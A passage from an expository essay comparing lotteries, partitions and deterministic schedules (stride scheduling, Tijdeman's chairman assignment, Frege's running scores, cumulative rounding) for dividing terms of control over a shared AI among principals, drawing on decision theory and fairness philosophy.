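An AI that keeps improving produces the same pattern in reverse, with most of the value at the end. If its output doubles every 12 terms, the 60 draws are worth about 33 equal ones. The designer could shorten the later terms so that each draw covers equal value, but this works only if the principals agree on how much each term is worth. If A cares equally about every term and C strongly prefers early ones, the same 60 draws are worth 60 equal draws to A and 19 to C.

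### Draws that move together

Independent draws can cancel each other out because losing one says nothing about losing the next. Positive correlation weakens this. If every pair of draws has correlation r, the variance of the realised share is 1 + r(n − 1) times what it would be with independent draws. Surveys that sample people in clusters have the same problem, because neighbours tend to resemble each other, and CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, from an archive of statistical software, gives the corresponding formula. The effective number becomes:

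n/(1 + r(n − 1))

If the draws have a correlation of r with one another, they are equivalent to at most 1/r independent draws, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.1, 60 draws are equivalent to fewer than nine independent draws, and a million are equivalent to just under ten.

A small advantage for winners is enough to produce such a correlation. If every winner adds one ball of its own to the original urn of ten after its term, C's chance in each future term, calculated before the first draw, is still exactly 20%. A designer who checks only the averages will therefore find nothing wrong. But any two draws now have a correlation of 1/11, and a lucky start can decide who dominates the urn. C's spread over 60 terms is 13 points instead of 5.2, and it never falls below 12 however long the draws continue.

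Correlation that fades over time does less harm. Suppose that at the end of each term the controller has a 50% chance of staying on, and otherwise the principals hold a new draw. Neighbouring terms are then strongly correlated, but distant terms are hardly correlated at all. The 60 terms count as about 20 independent draws, and 600 terms would count as about 200, so the effective number of draws keeps growing as terms are added. This arrangement also cuts the average number of handovers from 37 to 18, which may justify a spread of 9 points.

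Unequal parcels and correlation can occur together. If all pairs of draws have the same correlation, then:

1/(effective number) = r + (1 − r) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With C's discount factor of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 7.

### Splitting a stake and adding to it

The common claim that a lottery's risk evens out over enough plays is true of the realised share but can be badly wrong about the amount at stake. The economist Paul Samuelson examined this mistake in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963).

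Samuelson offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss: they would win $200 for a correct call and lose $100 for a wrong one. One colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. The colleague was relying on the law of large numbers, and would come out ahead more than 99% of the time, since 34 correct calls out of 100 are enough. Samuelson replied that the colleague should have asked for 100 smaller bets.

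| Offer | Average gain | Spread | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet: win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| 100 bets: win $200 or lose $100 each time | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| 100 bets: win $2 or lose $1 each time | $50 | $15 | $100 |

The colleague's version multiplies the average gain by 100 and the spread by 10, so the risk grows in dollars but shrinks relative to the average gain. Splitting the original bet into 100 pieces does not change the average gain and divides the spread by 10.

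Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth that a sequence of such bets could lead to should also refuse the sequence. When only the last bet remains, the person would rather not take it, whatever has happened so far. The last bet therefore makes the sequence worse, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier bet in turn, back to the first. The proof assumes that people maximise expected utility.

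The sizes of the possible gains and losses matter as well as the chance of coming out ahead. Few people who could afford the loss would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. Samuelson also showed that always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off can produce circular preferences. Suppose X brings a small gain just over half the time and a large loss otherwise, Y changes nothing, and Z brings a small loss just over half the time and a large gain otherwise. Someone following the rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

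The theorem applies less widely than its reputation suggests. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence may be worth accepting if the single bet becomes attractive at higher levels of wealth and losses at lower levels aren't catastrophic. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and showed that accepting a long run of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite usual. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers people who mind a given gamble less as they get richer. This debate is only about who should accept the larger total risk, so it doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table.

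Samuelson applied the same distinction to insurance. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. Its owners become safer if the number of owners doubles too, so that each holds a smaller piece of more ships. Cozzolino, in *Introduction to Reprints of 'Risk and Uncertainty'*, attributes this to variance being proportional to the square of the stake, so halving a stake cuts its variance to a quarter. Splitting a stake into n equal, independent pieces gives each piece 1/n² of the original variance, and together they have 1/n of it. This is the n in the formula for C's share.

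Splitting a fixed 1,800 days into more terms makes C's result more predictable, both as a share of the total and in days. Adding another 1,800 days of 30-day terms reduces the spread of C's share from 5.2 percentage points to 3.7, but increases the spread in days from 93 to 131. Which figure matters depends on whether C cares about its fraction of the total or about how much work it gets done.

Some risk remains even when the lottery is split into many small ones. Samuelson compared a lottery owner who has sold every ticket, and so makes the same profit whoever wins, with a casino, which has the odds in its favour but could still go broke through a run of bad luck. A principal with a partition is like the lottery owner, while one with 10,000 draws is like the casino, although its risk may be too small to worry about.

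The mistake is easiest to make when the principals expect to share a series of AIs. They might hold one decisive draw for each AI and assume that their luck will even out. If C would always prefer a guaranteed fifth of each AI to a one-in-five chance of controlling all of it, however many AIs it had already won, then by Samuelson's argument C should also refuse a hundred such draws in a row. Their luck may also barely even out. If each AI is worth twice as much as the one before, the discount formula applies in reverse with d = 0.5, and the effective number of draws never exceeds 3. C's share of the total value would then have a spread of at least 23 percentage points, however long the series.

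## What the uncertainty costs each principal

Whether a spread of 5 or 40 percentage points should worry C depends on what C can do with different amounts of control. If C's most useful work fits into the first few months, a guaranteed 20% is better for C than any lottery with the same average. If C's project needs more time than that, as the 600-day telescope survey does, C should want the lottery.

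A principal's *valuation* is how much each possible realised share is worth to it. We assume for now that only the total matters, so C doesn't care which terms it wins or who controls the others.

### Four shapes of valuation

If a valuation is *concave*, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, as with slices of pizza when you're hungry. If it is *linear*, every unit is worth the same. If it is *convex*, each extra unit is worth more than the one before. This is often true at first when you learn a language, because you learn a few phrases in the first fifty hours and can start combining them in the next fifty. If it is a *threshold* valuation, the units are worth nothing until you have enough of them, as with coins for a bus fare.

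The table shows C's average result on a scale where no control is worth 0 and full control is worth 1. In the threshold rows, this equals C's chance of getting enough control to meet the threshold.

| C's valuation | One draw | Ten draws | 100 draws | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: square root of the share | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| Linear: the share itself | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
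| Convex: square of the share | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| Threshold: C needs at least 10% | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Threshold: C needs at least 30% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0 |

One draw scores 0.20 in every row because C gets everything or nothing, and the valuations differ only for amounts in between. The score for ten draws is the average value of the possible numbers of wins, weighted by their chances. In the square-root case, C has an 11% chance of no wins (worth 0), a 27% chance of one (worth 0.32), a 30% chance of two (worth 0.45) and so on, which gives a score of 0.41. A partition would score 0.247 higher than one draw. Ten draws provide about 85% of that gain, and 60 provide 98%.

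If the draws are equal and independent, adding more never hurts a principal with a concave valuation. Suppose C runs eleven draws and discards one at random. The remaining ten are statistically equivalent to ten new draws, and the share of them that C wins is, on average, its share of the eleven. Using ten draws instead of eleven therefore adds noise to C's share without changing its average. That noise lowers C's expected value if its valuation is concave and raises it if its valuation is convex.

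This pattern doesn't hold when a principal needs a minimum share of control. If C needs at least 30%, or 540 days, the best number of equal draws is three. Each term then lasts 600 days, so one win is enough, and C has a 49% chance of winning at least once. With four draws, C's chance of reaching 30% drops to 18%, because each win brings only 25% and C needs two.

### Measuring the cost in days

A designer can make scores between 0 and 1 easier to interpret by converting them into days. In economics, the *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) gives the example of someone for whom a 50–50 chance of $10 or nothing is as good as $4 for sure. That person is *risk averse*, because $4 is less than the gamble's average of $5. A risk-seeking person's certainty equivalent would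 be above $5.

With the square-root valuation, one decisive draw is worth 0.20 to C, the same as a guaranteed 4% share, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. C should therefore accept any guarantee above 72 days in place of a lottery that averages 360. Ten draws are worth as much to C as a guaranteed 302 days, and 60 draws as much as 354. The uncertainty is therefore equivalent to losing 288 days with one draw, 58 with ten and 6 with 60. With the squared valuation, C would give up the single draw only for a guarantee of at least 805 days.

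Small principals lose proportionally more from the uncertainty. If D has a 1% share and the same square-root valuation, 60 draws give it an average of 18 days, but D should trade those draws for a guaranteed eight days.

### The loss approximation

A designer can estimate the loss without working through every possible number of wins. Let s be the realised share and u(s) its value. Close to the intended share p, a smooth valuation looks like a straight line plus a bend:

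u(s) ≈ u(p) + u′(p)(s − p) + ½u″(p)(s − p)²

Here u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is its curvature, which is negative for a concave valuation. Now average over the possible results of the draws. The slope term disappears because s averages p. The average of (s − p)² is the variance of the realised share, p(1 − p)/n. So:

loss from spread ≈ −½u″(p) × p(1 − p)/n

For the square-root valuation, the curvature at 20% is about −2.8, so the formula gives a loss of about 0.224/n. With 60 draws that is 0.0037, close to the true loss of 0.0039. With ten draws it is 0.022, well below the true loss of 0.038, because C still has an 11% chance of winning nothing and the square-root curve is extremely steep near zero. For the squared valuation, the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the formula is exact and the loss is negative (a gain).

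Quadrupling the number of draws halves the spread but cuts the loss to a quarter, which is why the first few draws help so much. If the draws are unequal or correlated, n is the effective number of draws and the formula is less accurate. With one decision worth half the total and a million small draws for the rest, n is 4, as before, and the formula gives a loss of 0.056. The true loss is 0.039, about the same as with ten equal draws.

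The formula also assumes that a principal dislikes uncertainty only because its valuation is curved. Some theories of rational choice, including the rank-dependent theories that Bradley and Stefánsson discuss, allow a principal to give bad results extra weight whatever the shape of its valuation. In one simple version, C values a lottery as if it had to run the lottery twice and keep the worse result. Even with a linear valuation, one draw is then worth 0.04 to C, ten are worth 0.13 and 60 are worth about 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a partition. The loss now shrinks only as fast as the spread, and the uncertainty left with 60 draws is as bad for C as losing about 52 days, instead of 6. A principal like this has a much better reason to hold out for a partition.

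### Risk aversion and repetition

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, connect risk aversion with how often a group chooses. If it chooses rarely, voters can't rely on the law of large numbers to even out the results, and risk-averse voters might take a sure outcome over a lottery even when they prefer the lottery's average result to that outcome. With the square-root valuation, C would take a guaranteed 10% over one decisive draw for this reason. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries suit choices such as where coworkers eat lunch each day or which song an internet radio station plays next, but they expect strong opposition to choosing the US president by lottery.

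Judging from the table, "frequently" can mean a modest number of draws. Ten draws remove most of the loss for a fairly risk-averse C, but not for D.

Brandl and colleagues also think people will accept a lottery more readily if the rule randomises less often. They analyse a rule, proposed earlier by other researchers, that uses chance only when no option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. This lowers the uncertainty, but principals can lose their shares. If B and C both rank A's project second, it beats B's 70–30 and C's 80–20, so the rule chooses it every time and C gets nothing for its 20%.

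### Dividing resources among moral theories

Philosophers have debated a similar choice for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose a banker plans to give away most of her earnings. She is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* models the theories as two people who own 60% and 40% of her money and can spend it or trade with each other. Here they have nothing to trade, so under this approach the banker should split her donations 60/40, which is a partition.

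Lloyd stipulates that neither theory is risk loving, so under each, a guaranteed donation is at least as good as a lottery with the same average. This assumption excludes the cases where a partition does worst, which are convex valuations and thresholds that a theory's own portion can't meet. The example therefore supports a partition only for principals who are risk averse or risk neutral.

Lloyd has a good argument against using a single lottery for everything, even as a fallback. In a proposal by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, the theories bargain over what to do, and such a lottery is one possible fallback if they can't agree. Suppose the health theory values money by its square root and the other theory values it linearly. For the health theory, a guaranteed 36% of the money is then as good as a 60% chance of all of it, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. This poor fallback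 weakens its bargaining position, and the standard bargaining formula gives it only half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why its attitude to risk should reduce its share. C's position would be even weaker, because any guarantee above 72 days would be better than its fallback.

When things can't be divided, Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each unit. As the units get smaller and more numerous, the result approaches a partition. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop the approach further in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, but they disagree about lotteries. They imagine someone with 10% confidence in a theory that recommends killing one person to save two from a runaway trolley. One of the three finds it plausible that this person should kill with 10% probability, and another finds this wildly unattractive.

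Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore describe an alternative without randomness, in which the person takes the option most likely to win the lottery. This might be sensible for one person facing one terrible choice. If A, B and C used it separately for each of the 60 terms and made no deals, A would control the AI for all 60.

Another of Lloyd's examples shows how a partition can fail a small owner. Someone is choosing a career, and one of her moral theories favours climate research, which she can only do full time. That theory owns only part of her working life and may be unable to obtain the rest. If so, the fallback is for her to work in software and give the theory's share of her earnings to climate charities.

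### Time lotteries

A lottery could give the climate theory a chance at the whole career. Roy (2020), in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an arrangement like this a time lottery. Roy considers a person who divides their time among competing values, with 1% allotted to altruism. Roy thinks a 20% chance of 5% of the person's life would serve altruism better than a guaranteed 1%, because doing good takes a lot of research and reflection before it produces results.

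Roy's model explains how returns could increase. Some of the altruistic hours go into working out where to give, and the rest into earning money to donate. The good done is the product of the research and the earnings. Suppose each grows as the 0.75 power of the time available. Doubling the time then multiplies each by only 1.68, which is a diminishing return, but multiplies their product by 2.83. A 50% chance of twice the time is therefore about 41% better than the original amount for certain. In Roy's own example the advantage is almost 50%.

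Roy gives the argument only about a 50% chance of being roughly right. Returns probably stop increasing after a couple of years of full-time work. Roy recommends time lotteries for people less than about 1–20% altruistic, and thinks returns will already be diminishing at 30% or more. The person's other values may also require compensation for the risk, and the losers have to stand aside as promised.

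Roy's lottery is for only 5% of a life. A single decisive draw usually gives the winner more control than it needs. If C needs 540 days, winning all 1,800 wastes 1,260 of them. A better lottery would give C a two-in-three chance of exactly 540 days and otherwise nothing. C's average would still be 360 days, but its chance of success would be 67%, compared with 49% from three equal draws and 20% from one. No arrangement with the same average can do better, because getting at least 540 days more than two-thirds of the time would raise C's average above 360.

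The same reasoning works for any valuation that starts at zero, rises steeply and then flattens out. A principal whose share is below the amount of control with the highest value per day should want a lottery for that amount, and one whose share is above it should want a partition. With the squared valuation, value per day keeps rising up to 1,800 days, so C should want a lottery for all 1,800. With the square root, value per day falls from the first day, so C should never want to gamble.

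The number of days the other principals get depends on whether C wins or loses. If A and B divide the remaining days five to three, A gets about 788 days when C wins and 1,125 when C loses. This uncertainty makes A no worse off if its valuation is linear, but worse off if it is concave, so the two might trade.

### A fair chance and a fair result

C might gladly take a gamble that treats C unfairly, or dislike the risk in a fair one, so fairness needs a separate argument.

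*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) gives the classic example. Two people have equally good claims to something that only one can have. You can toss a coin or give it to the first person. If both results are equally good, the usual theory of choice under uncertainty implies that the two procedures are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

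A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson associate with the philosopher John Broome, is to include fairness in the description of each result. Winning through a fair toss is then a different result from receiving the good as a favour, and a person can prefer the toss without violating the usual theory. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but say someone still has to specify how to redescribe the results without creating contradictions.

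Diamond's example gives a reason to prefer any of the draws to handing A the whole AI, but it gives no reason to choose between one draw and 60, because C's chance of controlling each term is 20% either way. Brandl and colleagues also observe that a repeated lottery is fair beforehand regardless of the number of rounds. One draw and 60 draws differ in how fair the results are afterwards.

Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains Broome's theory that fairness requires people to receive goods in proportion to the strength of their claims. On this view, when two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, a lottery is only second best, because it gives them equal chances but unequal results. Giving the good to neither would be perfectly fair, though usually a waste. Two rival firms might even prefer that to a coin toss that could put the other firm ahead.

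Broome calls a chance of winning a lottery a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim. A surrogate makes sense when the good can't be divided, but AI time mostly can be, so on Broome's theory dividing it among the principals is fairer than any lottery. Broome would let a lottery's fairness outweigh some unfairness in the result. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, would consider the lottery's fairness only after making the result as fair as possible.

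Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that a chance even partly satisfies a claim. Suppose there is one can of food for several hungry people, and everyone gets a can opener before somebody allocates the can. Each person should want an opener, but it would be cruel to tell the losers that the openers were a partial meal. Henning thinks chances are similar, in that they matter when working out what to expect but leave the loser no better off afterwards. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree and defend a theory in which people can care about chances for their own sake.

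Many draws weaken Henning's objection, because C now receives mostly control and only a little surrogate, but they don't answer it. If outcomes that give C its full 360 days or more count as a shortfall of zero, C's average shortfall is 288 days with one draw, 87 with ten and 37 with 60. The part of its claim that C must take in chances alone therefore falls from 80% to about 10%. But if C loses all 60 draws, which is a one-in-a-million outcome, telling it that this hardly ever happens is no better than telling it that it had a fair chance. C can also ask why the designer left anything to luck when a partition was available, and replying that the risk was small is weak unless the draws had some other advantage.

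### What a loser can still claim

Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves open what people's claims are claims *to*, which matters a lot for an AI with 60 terms. Suppose C loses the first 20. If C had a separate claim to a fifth of each term, the 20 fair draws have dealt with those claims as well as a lottery can, and C's chance in the next draw should stay at 20%. If C's claim is to a fifth of the 1,800 days, it is still owed 360 days with only 40 terms left, and its chance in each remaining draw would have to rise to 30% to get them on average. The wording "C has 20%" alone doesn't settle which of these the principals meant.

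Philosophers disagree about a simpler version, with one good and a second lottery. Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, proposes that people have two kinds of claim. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, explains that a fair lottery satisfies the loser's procedural claim to a fair chance, but the loser keeps a claim to the benefit. On Broome's view, the loser has already received a fair chance as a surrogate for the benefit, and so is left out of the second lottery.

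In the test case, two sailors fall overboard in a storm and the ship has one buoy. The captain draws lots, but before anyone throws the buoy to the winner, two more sailors fall in. Vong takes Broome's view to require a redraw among the winner and the two newcomers. That would give each of the original pair a one-in-six chance overall and each newcomer a one-in-three chance, just for falling in later. Vong would instead redraw among all four, with a 25% chance each. Broome objects that this ignores the first winner's victory. Le Blevennec agrees with that objection and supports a weighted redraw, with a 50% chance for the first winner, 25% for each newcomer and nothing for the first loser. This gives everyone a 25% chance overall.

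The same problem would arise if new principals joined after one decisive draw but before the winner took control. With 60 draws, the principals could adjust the shares for the terms they hadn't yet drawn and keep the earlier results.

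## Replacing independent draws with a schedule or a partition

Leaving the shares to luck is easiest to defend if the draws already amount to a partition in practice, which they do if they pass three tests:

- Every realised share lands within a margin that the principals agreed on beforehand.
- The remaining spread costs the principals less than agreeing on a partition would.
- The parcels are interchangeable, so a principal cares how many it gets and doesn't mind which.

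With sixty monthly draws, C's share of the draws falls within 5 percentage points of its 20% only about 74% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 250 draws.

Independent draws avoid the time lost negotiating a partition. Suppose the AI stands idle during the talks. With the square-root valuation, the spread left by 60 draws is as bad for C as losing six days. C would also lose six days from a 30-day delay, because its share is one fifth, so it should prefer the draws if the talks would take more than a month. With the same valuation, A loses less than C from the draws and more from a delay, so it should prefer the draws if the talks would take more than about a week.

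The parcels must be interchangeable for every draw to reduce a principal's risk. If flood forecasts are useful only shortly before the rainy season, a principal who wants them cares about perhaps 15 of the 60 terms, and the other 45 draws don't reduce its risk.

The cost test also assumes that a partition takes long negotiations, but a short calculation produces a schedule from the shares. Computer scientists have compared such schedules with lotteries in detail, though for a much smaller kind of parcel.

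### Sharing a processor by lot or in turn

An operating system divides a processor among many programs by letting each run for a fraction of a second at a time. Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) proposed choosing the next program by lottery in *Lottery Scheduling*. Each program holds tickets in proportion to its share, and the system draws a winning ticket for every slice of time.

For A, B and C, ten tickets are enough. A holds numbers 0 to 4, B holds 5 to 7 and C holds 8 and 9. For each term, the computer picks a random number from 0 to 9 and goes down the list of principals until it finds the one who holds that number. If the first ten numbers are 7, 2, 8, 8, 0, 5, 3, 9, 1 and 6, the controllers are B, A, C, C, A, B, A, C, A and B. A gets four terms instead of five, and C gets three instead of two.

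A year later, *Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1995) replaced the lottery with a fixed calculation. Each principal has a *stride*, a number inversely proportional to its tickets. Dividing 30 by the tickets gives A a stride of 6, B a stride of 10 and C a stride of 15. Each principal also has a counter, which starts at its stride. The principal with the lowest counter wins the term, and its counter then goes up by its stride. A principal with a small share has a large stride, so it waits longer for its next turn. In the table, ties go to the earlier letter.

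| Term | A's counter | B's counter | C's counter | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 | A |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 15 | B |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 15 | A |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 15 | C |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | 30 | A |
| 6 | 24 | 20 | 30 | B |
| 7 | 24 | 30 | 30 | A |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 30 | A |
| 9 | 36 | 30 | 30 | B |
| 10 | 36 | 40 | 30 | C |

After ten terms, the three principals have held control for exactly five, three and two of them. Every counter is then 30 higher than at the start, so the same order repeats for as long as the AI runs.

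Under the lottery, the typical gap between the slices a program receives and its entitlement grows with the square root of the number of slices, while under stride scheduling the gap between any two programs never exceeds one slice. Waldspurger and Weihl simulated a million slices for two programs with shares of 7 to 3. The smaller program's longest wait for its next slice was 39 slices under the lottery and 4 under stride scheduling. At 19 to 1, the smaller program's waits ranged from 1 to 194 slices under the lottery, while nearly all of them were exactly 20 under stride scheduling. The longest lottery waits are extremes from a million draws, and 60 draws would seldom produce results this bad.

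They also built stride scheduling into a version of the Linux operating system and ran pairs of programs for 30 seconds at ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. The measured ratio of the programs' speeds was always within 1% of the intended ratio. Each run had about 300 time slices, and a lottery with 300 independent draws would typically miss a 1:1 ratio by about 12%.

Waldspurger's *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (1995) describes how both methods can compensate a controller that stops early. If C hands the AI back after 15 days of a 30-day term, the lottery doubles C's tickets until C next wins. The stride method adds 7.5 to C's counter instead of 15, so C's next turn comes sooner.

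Stride scheduling is less accurate when one share is much larger than the others. Waldspurger and Weihl give the example of 101 programs, one with 100 tickets and the rest with one each. The large program gets the first 100 slices in a row instead of every second slice, which puts it 50 ahead. This can happen because the one-slice guarantee applies only to pairs of programs. To reduce this error, they arrange the programs in a tree and apply the method at each fork, first between large groups and then within them. In simulations this cut the largest error from 50 slices to 4.5.

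### Tijdeman's union of states

Robert Tijdeman had already found a stronger guarantee. In *The Chairman assignment problem* (1980), he imagines several states that form a union and choose a chairman every year. At any time, the number of chairmen each state has supplied should be proportional to its weight.

For k states, there is always an order that keeps every state's running total within this distance of its exact entitlement, at every date and for as long as the union lasts:

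1 − 1/(2k − 2)

The limit is half a term for two principals, three-quarters of a term for three and just under one term for a hundred. No smaller limit works for every set of shares. *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem* (Berthé, Carton and colleagues, 2024) credits Meijer with proving the exact limit in 1973. Meijer's proof didn't show how to find the order, but Tijdeman gave a fast method in 1980.

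For three principals, the method gives each term to the eligible principal with the earliest deadline. A principal is eligible for a term if, counting that term, it is at least a quarter of a term short of its entitlement, so winning can put it at most three-quarters of a term ahead. Its deadline is the term by which it would be three-quarters of a term short if it won nothing more.

In the first term, A is due 0.5 of a term, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so only A and B are eligible. A wins because its deadline is the second term and B's is the third. By the second term, A is due one term and has had one, so it isn't eligible. B wins because its deadline is earlier than C's. A and C tie for the third term, and A wins because its letter comes first. C is the only eligible principal for the fourth. The full order is A, B, A, C, A, B, A, C, A, B, the same as the schedule at the start. Its largest error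 is 0.7 of a term, when B has had two of the first nine terms and is due 2.7. The stride table's largest error is one term, when A has had five terms and is due four.

A two-term example shows why three-quarters is the best possible limit when shares can change. Suppose A, B and C have shares of 50%, 25% and 25% in the first term and 0%, 50% and 50% in the second. Giving the first term to B or C puts that party three-quarters of a term ahead of its share. Giving it to A means B and C are each due three-quarters of a term by the end of the second, and whichever of them doesn't get the second term ends up that far behind.

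*Fair on-line scheduling of a dynamic set of tasks on a single resource*, by Baruah, Gehrke and colleagues, points out that Tijdeman's work also applies to tasks competing for one shared machine. For the 101 programs, his work guarantees an error of less than one slice.

### Frege's running scores

Tijdeman's method needs to know future shares to find the deadlines. If the shares might change, the principals can instead give each term to whoever is furthest behind. The logician Gottlob Frege proposed something close to this for German elections, probably in 1918.

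*A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner, 2019) describes a system in which each constituency elects one representative every five years. Candidates keep a running score, and each election adds their new votes to it. The candidate with the highest score wins and then loses points equal to the average score of all the candidates. Votes for losing candidates count again next time, so a steady minority eventually wins.

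Their worked example has the same shares as A, B and C, with ten voters who split 5, 3 and 2 every time. The first ten winners are A, A, B, A, C, A, B, A, B and A. C wins once when it should win twice, because early wins take few points and the strongest candidate gets most of them. The first win takes 3 points, but the number needed reaches 10 by the eighth election and stays there. After that, the winners' shares move towards 50%, 30% and 20%.

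In Frege's own examples, with 1,000 voters and 25 candidates, the number of votes deducted from the winner settles only after 184 elections, or 920 years. Harrenstein and colleagues fix this by deducting the full number of votes cast from the first election onward. With up to three candidates, each candidate's number of wins is then always its entitlement rounded up or down. With four or more, a candidate can win fewer elections than its entitlement rounded down.

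Knowing future shares in advance matters more as the number of principals grows. Liu and Reis report in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (2025) that when shares become known only one term at a time, the best possible limit is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which a simple greedy rule achieves. For three principals, this is five-sixths of a term, slightly above Tijdeman's three-quarters. For a hundred, it is about 4.2 terms, while Tijdeman's limit stays below one.

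### How many draws match a schedule

These limits make it possible to say how many independent draws a schedule is worth. If a schedule of m terms ends within one term of a principal's entitlement, it misses the principal's share by at most 1/m. For n independent draws to have a spread that small:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = 1/m, so n = p(1 − p)m²

| Terms in the schedule | Draws with the same error for C | Draws with the same error for A |
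|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 60 | 576 | 900 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 160,000 | 250,000 |

The principals would have to draw about every three days instead of monthly to match a 60-term schedule for C. Even this comparison favors the draws, because it compares their typical error with the schedule's worst error. Repeating the ten-term order six times leaves no error, which no number of independent draws can guarantee.

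A schedule also limits the gaps between turns. In Tijdeman's order, C never waits more than five terms, or 150 days, whereas under independent draws it will probably wait about a year at some point.

Independent draws can keep realised shares within a loose margin of the intended ones, but they are an inefficient way to meet a tight margin. If the principals want a close match and have no other reason to randomise, they should use a schedule.

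### Random draws with controlled totals

They may want chance for another reason, though, and they can keep some of it without accepting the full spread of results. Waldspurger's thesis describes a hybrid in which one random number picks several winners, evenly spaced through the tickets. If each draw fills five terms from ten tickets, the winning tickets are two apart, so they are either all the even numbers or all the odd ones. The even tickets give A three terms and B and C one each, while the odd tickets give A and B two each and C one.

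C gets exactly one term in each group of five, so its total is certain. A still averages half of the terms, but the spread of its total over 60 terms falls from about 3.9 terms to 1.7. A's and B's deviations from their expected shares can still build up, because each group of five is drawn independently.

The cumulative rounding method that Gölz and colleagues proposed for the European Commission removes this build-up for every principal. Before any results are known, each principal's chance of winning each term equals its share. After any number of terms, the number it has won is its exact entitlement rounded up or down. A wins exactly one term in every two, C exactly one in every five and B exactly three in every ten, but chance decides which terms each one wins.

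The method starts with a table of chances that has a row for each term and a column for each principal. A weighted coin toss raises some entries and lowers others, by amounts that leave every entry's average unchanged. The tosses continue until every entry is 0% or 100%. An ordinary version of this procedure would treat each row separately, but Gölz and colleagues link neighbouring rows, so that raising C's chance in one term lowers it in another term nearby.

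The same rounding explains the 55-year guarantee for the Commission, which replaces the 150-year wait under independent lotteries. Over 11 five-yearly lotteries, even the smallest state's entitlement rises by slightly more than two seats. Rounding up at the start and down at the end always takes away less than two seats, so the state must get at least one.

Linked draws suit a claim to a fifth of the 1,800 days because they raise C's chance after a run of losses. But if C has a separate claim to a fair chance in each term, earlier results shouldn't affect later draws, as they do when the draws are linked.

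Cumulative rounding balances the number of terms, but Gölz and colleagues warn that it may not balance their value. C could get exactly 12 terms, most of them low in value.

### Taking turns when early terms are worth more

Impatience is a common reason for terms to differ in value. A fixed order can eliminate the spread in outcomes that an impatient principal would still face with endless independent draws.

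The result comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again. Theorists often let the players use a public random signal, such as a coin toss, to decide whose preferred outcome to follow. Sylvain Sorin in 1986, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1991, showed that patient players can get the same average payoffs from a fixed sequence of outcomes instead.

How patient they must be depends on the number of outcomes they want to mix. Let d be the value of the next term relative to the current one, and suppose the terms go on forever. The current term is then worth a fraction 1 − d of all the value still to come. The rule is to give it to whichever principal is due the largest fraction of that value. With k principals, somebody is always due at least 1/k, so the winner never gets more than it is due if the term is worth no more than 1/k. This requires:

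d ≥ 1 − 1/k

For three principals, the threshold is two-thirds. Anyone below it would value a 30-day term a year away at less than 1% of one starting today, so realistic principals should meet the threshold easily.

At d = 0.9, the first term is worth 10% of the total value. A is owed 50% of the total, the largest share, so it gets the first term. It is then owed 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or 44% of what is left, while B is owed 33% and C 22%. A also gets the next two terms, after which B is owed the most. If the order continued forever, each principal would get exactly its share of the value. Stopping after 60 terms leaves out 0.2% of the total.

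The rule assumes that the principals are equally impatient. It also gives A the first three terms, after which A's share of the remaining value falls to 31%, and A would then have less reason to keep the agreement than it had at the start. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that sufficiently patient players can limit this drop by choosing a sequence that keeps everyone's future payoffs close to the target at every date.

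### Parcels that differ in size and kind

Physical resources can differ much more than terms do. A data centre, a rocket launch and a power station aren't interchangeable, and some are much bigger than others.

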